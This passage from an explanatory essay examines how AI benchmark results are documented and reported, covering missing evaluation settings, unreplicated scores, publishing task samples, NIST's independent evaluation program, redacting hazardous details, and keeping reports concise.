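Reuel and colleagues also report that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, equivalent to three of 28 fields. The figure is low partly because much of the documentation came from a separate collection of benchmark descriptions, which covered only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark is therefore probably one that the collection didn't include, and its creators may have documented it well in a paper. Some of the missing settings may likewise be in an appendix, but a reader who relies on leaderboards won't see them.

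People also rarely check results. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks had a score from only one party. Several organizations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and in 52% of those their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of those differences must be due to chance, because the researchers used the same threshold regardless of how many tasks a benchmark has. Others probably come from differences in the setup, which readers can't identify if nobody reports the settings.

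### Secret tests, hazardous details and long reports

If an evaluator publishes every task, readers can check them all, but developers can also train on them, and the suite then stops working as a held-out test. The evaluator can instead publish a sample. Reed and colleagues argue that releasing a single example carries much less risk of contamination than releasing the whole test, and would already improve on the three reports they studied.

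One example shows what the tasks are like, but it is little evidence of their quality. If a tenth of the tasks in a suite are faulty, a single random example has a 10% chance of being faulty, while a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one faulty task. Publishing 20 tasks out of several hundred seems a reasonable sacrifice for this. The evaluator has to choose the sample at random or explain how it differs from the rest of the suite. The public questions in Humanity's Last Exam, for example, are not a random sample.

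Evaluators can also publish a suite after retiring it. Once a suite has become too easy for the leading models, publishing it does little harm and lets outsiders check the old results for faulty tasks or biased scoring. But if a company cites a private test when it releases a model, readers may have to wait a year or more to find out whether the test was any good.

A third approach is for an independent body to keep the tests and publish the scores. NIST began such a program, AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. It will start with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that the program will grade models in selected areas on data that others don't have. This makes it harder for developers to prepare for the exact questions. Readers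 still can't inspect the tasks, but the people who write them aren't selling the model.

Some details are dangerous to publish or commercially sensitive. A question about modifying a virus could help someone who wants to cause harm, and a full account of how a developer got around a model's safeguards could help attackers do the same. McCaslin and colleagues suggest blacking out the dangerous parts of example questions and leaving enough to show how complex the task is. If a detail can't be made public at all, the developer can show it to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report.

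A reviewer's statement that "we reviewed the elicitation" could mean a week with the transcripts or an hour with a slide deck. It would help if reviewers listed what they saw, what they asked for and didn't get, and whether the developer could edit their text. METR's published assessments of Anthropic's models include some of this information, and without it readers would not know how much of the evidence had been redacted.

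Length is also a problem, because a full account of one evaluation can take many pages and a developer may run dozens of evaluations. McCaslin and colleagues found that an evaluator can meet many of STREAM's criteria in a few sentences each, and they provide a three-page template. Reuel and colleagues doubt that forms will solve the problem, because people have rarely filled in similar ones. Their system collects the information automatically and displays a plain summary for officials and other non-specialists, and the detailed settings for researchers. This should save readers time, but the system can't collect unpublished information.

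Not every test needs a full report. Some developers use benchmarks only as a quick check on whether a change to a model helped, and Jo and Wilson accept that use. But putting a score from one of these checks in an announcement is a problem.

The most important limits should be in the sentence that people are likely to copy. A one-sentence summary of the coding model's results could be "The model fixed about half of a set of recent bugs in open-source Python projects on its first try." The budget, the scaffold and the margin of error can go in the full report.
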